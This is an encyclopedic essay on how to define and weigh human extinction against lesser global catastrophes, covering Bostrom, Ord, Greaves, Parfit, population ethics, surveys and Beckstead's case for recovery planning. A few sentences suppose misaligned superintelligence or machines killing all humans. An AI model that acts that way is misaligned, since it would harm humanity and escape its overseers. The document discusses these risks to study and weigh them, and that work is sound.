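# Human extinction or lesser catastrophe: how to frame the danger from technology, and over what period

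## What counts as extinction, as existential catastrophe and as global catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of all human beings. Since the first atomic bomb, scientists and philosophers have argued that technology could cause it, through nuclear war, engineered disease, machine intelligence or some future invention. Other writers think the danger to plan for from the same technologies is a catastrophe that kills a great many people but leaves survivors. They disagree partly about facts and partly about values, but some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. An estimate of danger has to name an outcome and a period, and writers differ on both. "A 10% risk" could refer to the death of everyone by 2100, the death of one person in ten within five years, or a world government that nobody ever overthrows.

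In this literature, an existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophe is severe worldwide harm, and a lesser catastrophe is a global catastrophe that leaves survivors, whether or not they rebuild.

### From nuclear war to emerging technologies

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) dates the first man-made example to the first detonation of an atomic bomb, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That is physically impossible, but the people involved could not yet be sure, and Bostrom counts something as a risk if the best available judgement leaves some probability of disaster. The American and Soviet arsenals then created a much larger risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of a nuclear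 war between the two countries at between one in three and even. After the Cold War, the cosmologist Martin Rees, in his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), judged that tens of thousands of bombs were now far less likely to devastate civilisation. He worried instead about the harm that a small group, or one fanatic, could do to everyone else with biotechnology and computing.

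Bostrom had gone further in 2002, calling nuclear war and asteroid strikes mere preludes to the risks of the twenty-first century. He ranked the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology (self-replicating machines the size of bacteria) above nuclear war as a cause of sudden extinction, and placed badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens a little below nuclear war. According to *Existential risk*, by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study such risks. Analysts cannot count machines that nobody has built, as they can warheads, and Bostrom conceded in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that most of the risk over the next century may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous statistical method assigns a precise probability.

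### The definitions

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An endurable risk may do enormous damage, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal risk kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk, for Bostrom, is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He counts a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as endurable despite the horror, since humanity could eventually recover.

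In 2013 Bostrom made two changes to the wording. Extinction now had to be "premature", and the potential in question became potential for "desirable future development". He also divided the category into four classes:

- human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity (roughly, the most control over nature that is feasible);
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets that far;
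- flawed realization, in which it gets there in a form that is dismal and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there in good order and later loses everything.

Most earlier discussion, he noted, had dealt only with extinction.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, names three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. The destruction need not be total. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that collected his statements on the point, Ord leaves the thresholds vague but insists that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

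The threshold for a global catastrophe is much lower. Bostrom and Cirkovic use the term loosely, for serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An event that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage qualifies, even if some region escapes unscathed, while one that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage does not. They deliberately leave the definition vague between those figures. By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times, and their partial list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

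Forecasters need more precise definitions so that someone can judge whether the event happened. One forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Ten per cent of the present population is about 800 million people, roughly eighty times the death toll that Bostrom and Cirkovic are sure would count as a global catastrophe. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, which falls well short of the tournament's threshold. Forecasters using such a definition can therefore give "catastrophe" a low probability even if they think something as bad as that war is likely.

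Writers mix these terms up. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, but the headline of an article on the science news site Phys.org, *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, presented this as the chance of extinction. Ord's figure includes collapses and dystopias in which people go on living, so his probability of extinction alone cannot be higher and may be much lower. Specialists can also be unclear, as in a paper cited by Convergence Analysis that gives each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", which could mean the chance of causing a catastrophe or of creating a risk of one.

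### Four cases

The categories overlap, as four hypothetical events illustrate. In the first, a war kills half of humanity and the survivors rebuild within a few generations. In the second, the same war kills the same people, but civilisation never returns. In the third, a world tyranny takes power with little bloodshed and lasts as long as humanity does. In the fourth, a plague leaves 4,000 people alive.

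| Case | Death of all humans | Existential catastrophe (Bostrom, Ord) | Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | Forecasting thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War kills half, then recovery | No | No | Yes | Catastrophe |
| War kills half, permanent collapse | No | Yes | Yes | Catastrophe |
| Lasting world tyranny | No | Yes | Yes by the wording, no by the death toll | Neither |
| Plague leaves 4,000 | No | Only if the survivors never recover | Yes | Extinction |

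None of the four is extinction in the strict sense, but three are, or could become, about as bad for the long-term future.

The two wars differ only in whether the survivors ever regain a civilisation with comparable prospects. Bostrom's 2002 scheme classes the war with recovery as an endurable disaster, however many it kills, and the war without recovery as a "crunch", in which human life continues but its development is permanently thwarted. In his 2013 scheme, the war without recovery is an unrecovered collapse, one variety of permanent stagnation. Ord calls it unrecoverable collapse. The forecasting thresholds cannot distinguish the two wars, because both kill the same number of people on the same schedule. A forecast of the chance that 10% of humanity dies therefore does not give the chance of non-recovery, which forecasters have to be asked for separately.

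The tyranny is an existential catastrophe under both Ord's and Bostrom's definitions. Ord would class it as an unrecoverable dystopia. Bostrom would class it as a plateau if the regime freezes technology near its present level, and as a flawed realization if the regime takes over a technologically mature world. It is less clear whether the tyranny is also a global catastrophe. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some such regimes would not qualify because deaths and economic losses would never spike. That reading relies heavily on the two numerical markers. A broader reading is better, because Bostrom and Cirkovic list worldwide tyrannies among their candidates for global catastrophe, and a population living in misery has suffered serious damage to its well-being. Under either reading, a question that counts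 deaths would not capture the tyranny.

Unlike the other definitions, the forecasting threshold counts the plague as extinction, because its 4,000 survivors fall below the 5,000 line. This is a reasonable rule for settling a forecasting question, since a population so small and probably scattered might well die out, but it relies on a guess about what happens next. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) separates three stages: how a disaster begins, how it grows to the scale of a global catastrophe, and how it then reaches everyone. It treats humanity's resilience as a separate layer of defence at the last stage. The plague has passed through the first two stages, but whether it will complete the third is still open. How Bostrom and Ord would classify it also depends on what happens to the survivors.

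### Why extinction is too narrow and "potential" too loose

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines these definitions more closely than anyone else cited here. She starts with the simplest proposal, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction should count. Second, it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolved or altered themselves into a new species, provided they kept the intelligence and sentience that make human survival matter so much. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

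Oddly, under this repair, if machines killed every human being and then built a large and happy civilisation of their own, that would be extinction in the everyday sense but need not be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's impartial standard. Most people who worry about human extinction would surely object, and the outcome would be classed as a catastrophe under a forecasting question that counts human survivors.

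Even the repaired version omits cases that analysts care about. Greaves lists a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a permanent and oppressive world regime, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. She proposes defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This assumes that premature extinction is enormously bad, and she notes that some theories of population ethics and some views about suffering deny that.

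Bostrom and Ord use the word "potential" to try to cover the wider group of cases. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as saying that he deliberately does not define exactly how the set of possible futures determines potential. Greaves tests three ways of defining this.

Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible; even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. She adds a more realistic case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. Because the best possible future is still available, humanity has lost no potential on this reading, though the definition should clearly cover such a takeover.

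Potential might instead mean the value we can expect if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. That definition excludes many of the cases people worry about, such as a locked-in tyranny, which is frightening because people will not be acting well.

The reading that survives is expected value: the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed a definition on this basis, five years before Ord's book returned to the language of potential. Greaves's version can be written as an inequality. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C were to happen, and E(X) its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

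E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is some large fraction. She suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable. She also requires the loss to be permanent, so that a short burst of terrible suffering followed by a normal future does not qualify.

Suppose, with invented numbers for the dictatorship case, that the future has an expected value of 100 before the takeover, immediate extinction has a value of 0, permanent tyranny is worth 5, and an overthrow would restore the full 100. If the chance of an overthrow is 1%, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The future has lost about 94% of its expected value, enough to count as an existential catastrophe even at the stricter threshold, although the best possible future is still worth 100. Ord would probably agree, because his own account of existential catastrophe includes cases with "some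 remote chance of recovery". Including them makes sense only if potential depends on probabilities, which supports Greaves's claim that the two approaches are equivalent once "potential" is properly understood.

The formula also gives a firmer answer about the plague, even before anyone knows whether the 4,000 will recover. If recovery would restore all the value and failure would leave none, the share of expected value lost equals the chance that they fail. If they have a 30% chance of success, the loss is 70%, which makes the plague an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but not with α at 90%. The two wars look alike on the day the fighting stops, and the evidence about what will follow is the same in both. Judged by expected value, the war itself is therefore an existential catastrophe in both cases or in neither. Judged by what eventually happens, only the war without recovery is one,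 but the people living through it could not be certain which war they were in. Greaves prefers the expected-value approach and allows that the other is reasonable. Expected value seems more useful for planning, since planners have to act before they know the outcome.

Greaves defines a catastrophe by what an event would bring about if it happened, with its past causes left as they were, rather than by what people would infer on learning of it. Suppose the dictators have secretly made their rule permanent, and the public finds out years later. The discovery ought to make everyone more pessimistic, but under her definition it is only evidence of a catastrophe, because the takeover had already done the harm.

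These definitions don't settle how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that nearly causes it. The philosopher Derek Parfit addressed that question by comparing a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone.

### Why a probability needs a date

Humanity will not last forever, so the probability of extinction with no end date is 1. An estimate is informative only if it has a time horizon, the period or end date it covers. The length of that period can change the figure a great deal. For example, a constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk "in this century" were fairly typical among those who had examined the issue, and warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. In the same passage he called the risk "over the next few centuries" significant, which is a weaker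 claim because a longer period allows more time for disaster. The introduction to *The Precipice* also describes a test for humanity "over the next few centuries", although Ord's estimate of one in six covers only the next hundred years.

The date of a catastrophe also depends on which event is used to mark it. For disasters with delayed effects, such as climate change, Ord uses the point of no return, according to Convergence Analysis. The last deaths could come long afterwards. Two people who agree on every fact about the climate could therefore give very different numbers if one is estimating how many people will be alive in 2100 and the other is estimating whether humanity's prospects will be ruined by then.

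Many estimates of the probability of these outcomes by a given date come from superforecasters. These are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. Nobody yet has a comparable record on questions about the end of the century.

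## The case for treating extinction as the central danger

### Parfit's comparison

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked whether the greater loss lies between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and the total war. He thought most people would choose the first, because it accounts for nearly all the deaths. With today's population of about 8 billion, the 99% war would kill roughly 7.9 billion people, and killing the survivors would add only 80 million. Parfit believed that the second loss would be very much greater.

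His reason is that, if humanity survives, everything that has happened so far may turn out to be a tiny part of its history. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Parfit compared that possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. The survivors of the 99% war could continue that history, but the total war would end it.

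He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would regret the future happiness that extinction prevented. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", which are science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret that extinction prevented the highest achievements, which were still to come. Parfit had particular hopes for ethics, because many people had studied it systematically without religious assumptions only since about 1960. One can therefore share his ranking without believing that more people are always better.

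The argument assumes that the surviving 1% would recover, that the future would be long, and that it would be good on balance. Parfit explicitly defends only the second assumption. The other two are easy to overlook, but the ranking can fail if either is false.

Parfit's ranking depends first on how likely the survivors are to recover. Let V be the value of a long and good future, and let r be the chance that the survivors regain a civilisation with comparable prospects. Suppose that peace would secure V for certain, and that V is so large that the immediate deaths can be ignored in the calculation. Compared with peace, the expected loss from the 99% war is then (1 − r) × V, and killing the survivors adds a further loss of r × V. The further loss is larger only if r is above one half. If r is 90%, it is nine times as large, which fits Parfit's "very much greater". If r is 30%, the loss from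 the 99% war is more than twice the further loss. Someone could therefore agree with Parfit about the value of the future and still reject his ranking if they thought recovery unlikely.

If the misery in the future would outweigh everything worthwhile in it, V is negative, and extinction is not the worst of the three outcomes once the deaths themselves are set aside. Parfit was hopeful that V is positive, but he called this hope "not irrational" and did not try to prove it.

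### Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom's 2013 paper estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there is room for 10^16 future lives (a billion times a billion, divided by a hundred). Bostrom called this estimate conservative and thought those lives could be considerably better than the average life today. He also estimated 10^52 lives for a civilisation that spreads through the reachable universe and runs most of its minds on computers.

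The lower figure is enough for his argument. Suppose that a programme reduces the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. With 10^16 lives at stake, it saves 100 million lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as saving a million people for certain. If the programme instead reduces the probability of a war that kills 99% of humanity and is followed by full recovery, the same reduction saves 7.9 billion × 10^-8, or about 79 lives, counting only the deaths in the war. On these assumptions, reducing the chance of extinction is worth more than a million times as much as reducing the chance of the lesser catastrophe by the same amount.

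Bostrom made an arithmetical slip in his example with the higher figure. He gave the 10^52 estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and considered reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. Readers in the forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation* worked out that the product is 10^30 lives, whereas the paper implies 10^20, so he understated his own case by a factor of ten billion. The slip doesn't weaken his conclusion, but it's a little disquieting that an error of that size makes no practical difference. Once the stakes are this large, almost any probability will justify almost any effort, and careful estimates of the risk no longer have much influence on the answer.

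Bostrom drew on this kind of reasoning for a rule of thumb he called maxipok, under which people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguished it from choosing the action with the best worst case. Since nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction, that rule would have people choose whatever would bring the most benefit if extinction were about to happen, which Bostrom thought implausible. Under maxipok, permanent tyranny and permanent collapse count the same as extinction. The rule also has a harsh consequence for lesser catastrophes, since a war that killed 99% of humanity would count as part of an OK outcome if the survivors eventually recovered. Someone who followed the rule strictly would worry about such a war mainly because the recovery might fail.

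The case for the rule depends on several ethical judgements, which Beckstead sets out as questions in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*: whether it matters that people exist in the future, whether additional periods of flourishing are worth less and less, whether to discount future benefits, and whether to maximise expected value in a single low-probability, high-stakes gamble. His answers all favour reducing existential risk, but different answers can undo the calculation. At a discount rate of 1% a year, for example, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, so the distant future adds almost nothing to the total. The case also rests on a factual assumption that humanity, if saved from one danger, would go on to enjoy most of those billion years, which the philosopher David Thorstad has challenged.

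Many people find the gamble hardest to accept. In Bostrom's example, we should prefer one chance in a hundred million of saving the whole future to the certain rescue of a million people, even though nobody could ever measure whether a programme had changed the risk by so little. But the case for working on extinction does not have to rest on such tiny probabilities. If governments could reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save an expected 8 million of the people now alive, even without counting future lives.

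### Whether people who never exist can lose anything

A person-affecting view of ethics leaves the 10^16 future lives out of the comparison. It holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who is never born cannot be worse off. Its supporters want to make people happier but are neutral about creating more happy people. If they are right, Parfit's ranking should be reversed, because a war that kills 99% of people does 99 times as much harm as killing the survivors would add.

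Parfit thought person-affecting ethics had a serious fault, which he called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government adopts a risky energy policy, and centuries later its buried nuclear waste escapes and kills thousands of people. The policy also changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living until the accident, the policy was not worse for any of them. Parfit thought it was still obviously open to moral objection, and concluded that the objection can't be that it harmed particular people.

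This reply shows that we should care how well future people fare, whoever they turn out to be, but not that their absence would be a loss. Saying that every additional life worth living makes the world better leads towards what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that the best outcome could be an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living. He wanted a theory that solved the non-identity problem and avoided this conclusion, but he admitted that he had not found one, and he was more confident in his judgement about extinction than in any theory he had to support it.

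The view that adding happy people is morally neutral has its own problems. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses one raised by the philosopher John Broome, the "greediness objection". If adding happy people is neutral, it should leave the rest of the moral balance unchanged. Broome pointed out that, on the most natural interpretation of neutrality, an outcome that harms existing people but also adds happy ones may count as no worse than before, because the supposedly neutral addition offsets the harm.

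A person-affecting view can still give strong reasons to prevent extinction. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, argues that when people give much higher estimates of the risk, or of how far anyone can reduce it, they disagree mostly about those facts and little about population ethics. That seems right about whether to act at all, but it doesn't restore extinction's special status. A person-affecting planner has 99% as much reason to prevent a war that kills 99% of people as one that kills everyone, and more reason if the first war is even slightly more likely.

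The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a related conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because those are complaints that actual people can make. It would follow that if everyone freely and contentedly decided to have no children, humanity could die out without anyone having done wrong.

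In reply to Finneron-Burns, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, focus on her assumption, which Frick shares, that merely possible people cannot have a claim to be brought into existence. They find nothing in the moral theories themselves that rules out such claims. A contractualist could therefore accept them, but would have to explain how to weigh the claims of 10^16 people who may never exist against those of people who do. Finneron-Burns and Parfit could also both be right, since she asks what makes it wrong to cause extinction and he asks how bad the outcome would be. His question seems more useful for planning against accidents and wars that nobody intends as the end of humanity.

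The philosopher Émile Torres denies that extinction itself involves any further loss. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls positions like Parfit's "further-loss views" and favours "equivalence views", on which the badness of extinction comes entirely from how it happens. On these views, extinction by nuclear war would be terrible because of the suffering and the early deaths, but a painless and voluntary end would not be bad at all. Torres also describes a third camp, the pro-extinctionists, who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

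Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* explains why many people think the deaths alone don't account for what is so terrible about extinction. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. A defender of equivalence can answer that violent extinction makes everyone die early and at once, which is bad enough to explain most of our horror. But this answer does not apply to universal childlessness, in which nobody dies early. Anyone who finds that prospect very bad has to explain why by something other than how people die.

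### Grounds that do not depend on counting lives

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that extinction matters to people who already exist. He imagines that you will live to a normal old age, but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In another version, nobody dies early but nobody can have children. Scheffler thinks that most of us would be deeply demoralised in either case, and that many activities would lose their point. People would struggle to stay committed to finding a cure for cancer that was decades away, or to reforming institutions that nobody would inherit. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in one specific sense our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. We manage to care about things even though we know that we will die, but the imminent disappearance of everyone else would threaten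 that ability far more.

Scheffler's argument appeals to people who feel no duty to create future generations, because it concerns what makes their own lives worthwhile. It also distinguishes extinction from lesser catastrophes, since even a terrible war leaves successors who might continue some of what people had begun. But it gives only limited support to Parfit's ranking. People are demoralised only if they know the end is coming, so a sudden war that killed everyone would demoralise nobody. One could reply that their unfinished work would still have come to nothing, whether or not they knew. Even so, the loss is roughly proportional to the number of people with projects today. A few centuries of successors might be enough to make those projects worthwhile, and the rest of the billion years would add little.

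Frick gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. He contrasts two reasons to ensure humanity's long-term survival. One is to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a wonder of nature may be. Someone who values blue whales in this way wants the species to continue, but not necessarily to have as many whales as possible. Frick can therefore agree with Finneron-Burns that unborn people have no complaint and still hold that we have moral reason to keep humanity going.

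On this view the difference between the 99% war and the total war is again large, because only the total war destroys the thing that has final value. The reasoning does not require 10^16 future lives or a gamble on tiny probabilities. But it is hard to say how much final value would balance 7.9 billion deaths, and without some idea of that we can't conclude, as Parfit does, that the last 1% matters more than the first 99%. Those who regard humanity as priceless will find his ranking easy to accept.

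Frick's argument also depends on what has to survive. *'Humanity'*, a later paper by Finneron-Burns, observes that most people, when pressed, do not think humanity is just all the living humans. They seem to think of it as something more like a corporate body, which exists independently of its members. If that body includes science, law and shared memory, a collapse could destroy much of it while thousands of people lived on, and the line between extinction and lesser catastrophe in Frick's argument would move.

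### What people think when researchers ask them

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They had lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

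They ran the experiment on 1,251 members of the British public, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students, assigning people at random to different versions. One version replaced the humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterilisation. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that spared some people and go on to a long future. In a fourth, the utopia condition, humanity went on to a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way" unless it went extinct. If 80% had died, it recovered first. The researchers also gave the plain and utopian versions to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Among participants who gave the expected ranking, the table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

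| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term consequences spelled out | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues explain the low figures in the plain version partly by sympathy for the victims, which draws attention to the immediate deaths. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, and in Britain more did so when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, although the American result fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues also suggest that people neglect the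 long term unless reminded of it, and a short reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad in both countries.

Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans remained unpersuaded, so inattention cannot fully explain their answers. Some of them may hold something like a person-affecting view. In a separate survey, the same researchers asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the answers averaged close to the midpoint of the scale. Others may have doubted that humanity would recover. The plain version gave no information about recovery and the reminder described it only as a possibility, so a participant who expected the deaths of 80% to lead to permanent collapse had good reason to see that as the greater loss. The utopia condition removed that doubt but also promised a wonderful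 future, so the experiment cannot show how much each change affected the answers.

The researchers suggest that careful reflection might lead more people to accept Parfit's ranking. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The evidence is weak, since the test measures a habit of resisting quick wrong answers and is a poor guide to moral judgement. The high figures among people devoted to the cause are also inconclusive. These people may have joined because they found the argument sound, or they may have learned the answer after joining.

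In more recent surveys, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 66% to 70% of American and Chinese participants thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, while 7% to 9% thought it would be good. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. So ordinary people are familiar with the idea that extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths themselves. But when another American sample ranked eight issues for society, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

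Coleman and colleagues also tried to get people to reason in terms of expected value. They asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, and then asked the same about the death of everyone in the world. People who had thought about the city first gave a median threshold of 9.5% for extinction, compared with 20% for the other participants, but they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare and education than the others did. A 10-to-15-minute training session in multiplying probabilities by stakes did not change priorities either. Bostrom's calculation evidently does not describe how most people decide what matters, though this does not show that they decide well.

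### Whether the future would be good enough

Participants in the utopia condition could assume that the future would be good, but its real value is uncertain. People's judgements of extinction seem to follow their expectations. In the survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). Our species will end at some point, and the philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to delay its end will come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons may favour survival for a time, but expects them eventually to favour hastening the end. If he is right, the value of survival may stop growing with each additional century, unlike in Bostrom's sum.

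William MacAskill, another philosopher concerned with the long-term future, accepts that the future could be enormously valuable, but argued in 2025 that improving it may matter as much as surviving to reach it. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and that if it does, the future will achieve 30% of its potential value. The expected value is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27% of the best possible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise this to 30%. Improving the surviving future from 30% to 40% of its potential, while leaving the risk of extinction unchanged, would raise it to 36%, a gain three times as large.

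Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* makes a similar argument against maxipok. It addresses people who accept strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our choices on the very distant future matter most, and argues that many other interventions rival reducing existential risk in expected value. Maxipok works well if all outcomes that avoid existential catastrophe are about equally good, but if some are several times better than others, aiming only for an OK outcome will give up a great deal of value.

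A defender of Bostrom can reply that extinction is certain to be permanent, whereas later generations may undo improvements we make to laws or values. That makes it much harder to improve a future millions of years long than the arithmetic in the example suggests. MacAskill's argument also does not make extinction any less of a loss compared with a war from which humanity fully recovers, but it does make the kind of recovery important. Survivors who rebuilt their numbers and technology under a lasting and brutal regime might keep only a small part of the value that Parfit hoped the remaining 1% would save.

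## The case for planning around catastrophes that leave survivors

People who think the long-term future matters most can still want to plan for disasters that leave survivors, because the survivors may never get civilisation back on course. Others reach the same conclusion without any concern for distant generations, since a disaster that kills billions is worth preventing for the sake of those it would kill. A third, political argument concerns what governments might do or neglect if they came to see extinction as the main danger. The three arguments rest on different evidence, and one could fail while the others hold.

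### Whether the damage would last

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) explained why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, worked on both extinction and lesser catastrophes. He was responding to a view he associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI) and parts of the effective altruism movement. On this view, the value of the very long-term future outweighs everything else, and humanity would eventually recover from any disaster short of extinction with its prospects much as before. Beckstead accepts that the long-term future matters this much but disputes the claim about recovery.

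He sorts disasters by the number of deaths, to avoid prejudging which ones do permanent damage. A level 1 event is a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic. A level 2 event is one that ends in extinction, such as a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. He compares two strategies for protecting humanity's long-term potential. A "level 2 focus" puts almost all the effort into extinction, while a "dual focus" tries to prevent and prepare for both levels.

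Beckstead argues for the dual focus by multiplying the probability of a level 1 event by the chance that civilisation never fully recovers from it. For almost every danger he knows of, a level 1 event is much more likely than a level 2 event. A nuclear war, for example, is far more likely to wreck global civilisation than to kill everyone through nuclear winter. He guesses that full recovery from a level 1 event is significantly more likely than not, but he allows some chance that it would fail. He therefore thinks the danger to the long-term future from level 1 events is roughly comparable to the danger from level 2 events. He gives no figures, and the comparison could go either way depending on how often societies recover from collapse.

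Beckstead's general reason for doubting recovery is that nobody knows why the last few centuries went so well. The historian David Christian told him that a species able to pass large amounts of knowledge between generations was more or less bound to end up using fossil fuels. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought less was inevitable. In his view, the Industrial Revolution required an unusual scientific culture that happened to develop in Europe, and without that culture no country would have invented antibiotics, digital computers or nuclear reactors. If Mokyr is right, survivors who lost that culture could not count on getting it back. Beckstead compares humanity to an inexperienced gardener with a redwood sapling. If the sapling loses 40% of its branches, the gardener can't be confident that it will reach its full height, even if it doesn't die at once.

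He also describes more specific ways the damage could last. Science needs enough researchers who know from experience how to do original work, students to learn it from them, innovators to turn discoveries into technology, and institutions to support them all. Fairly few places have all of this, so a disaster that hit those places hardest could stall science for decades or end it. During the stall, another disaster could cause human extinction, perhaps through existing weapons, since people can keep using technology they could no longer invent. Civilisation might also burn its remaining fossil fuels before finding replacements, which would make it harder to industrialise again.

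The political damage could be just as lasting. If the disaster weakened open societies, an authoritarian regime might gain the kind of influence the United States has today and use advanced technology to make its power permanent. Beckstead also expects a damaged world to handle later dangers worse. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, and a programme like that could cause a level 2 event if states went back to fighting often while technology kept improving. He also thinks a superintelligent machine with the wrong values is a greater risk if less thoughtful scientists build it for an authoritarian government in a violent world.

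Beckstead concedes that a catastrophe might improve humanity's prospects in some ways. It could prompt people to prepare for something worse, though he notes that the 1918 flu seems to have taught people much more about pandemics than about nuclear weapons. Some people also think modern progress does more harm than good, through its effects on animals, the environment and traditional cultures. He disagrees, and thinks society could correct many of these problems in ways far less harmful than a level 1 event. Finally, a disaster might set industry back further than science and social progress, so that humanity would be wiser by the time it invented dangerous technologies. He replies that it is hard to prepare for such technologies decades ahead, and that the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters more. He admits that he can't formally justify his overall judgement. The last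 argument depends heavily on whether institutions would recover faster than factories, which nobody knows.
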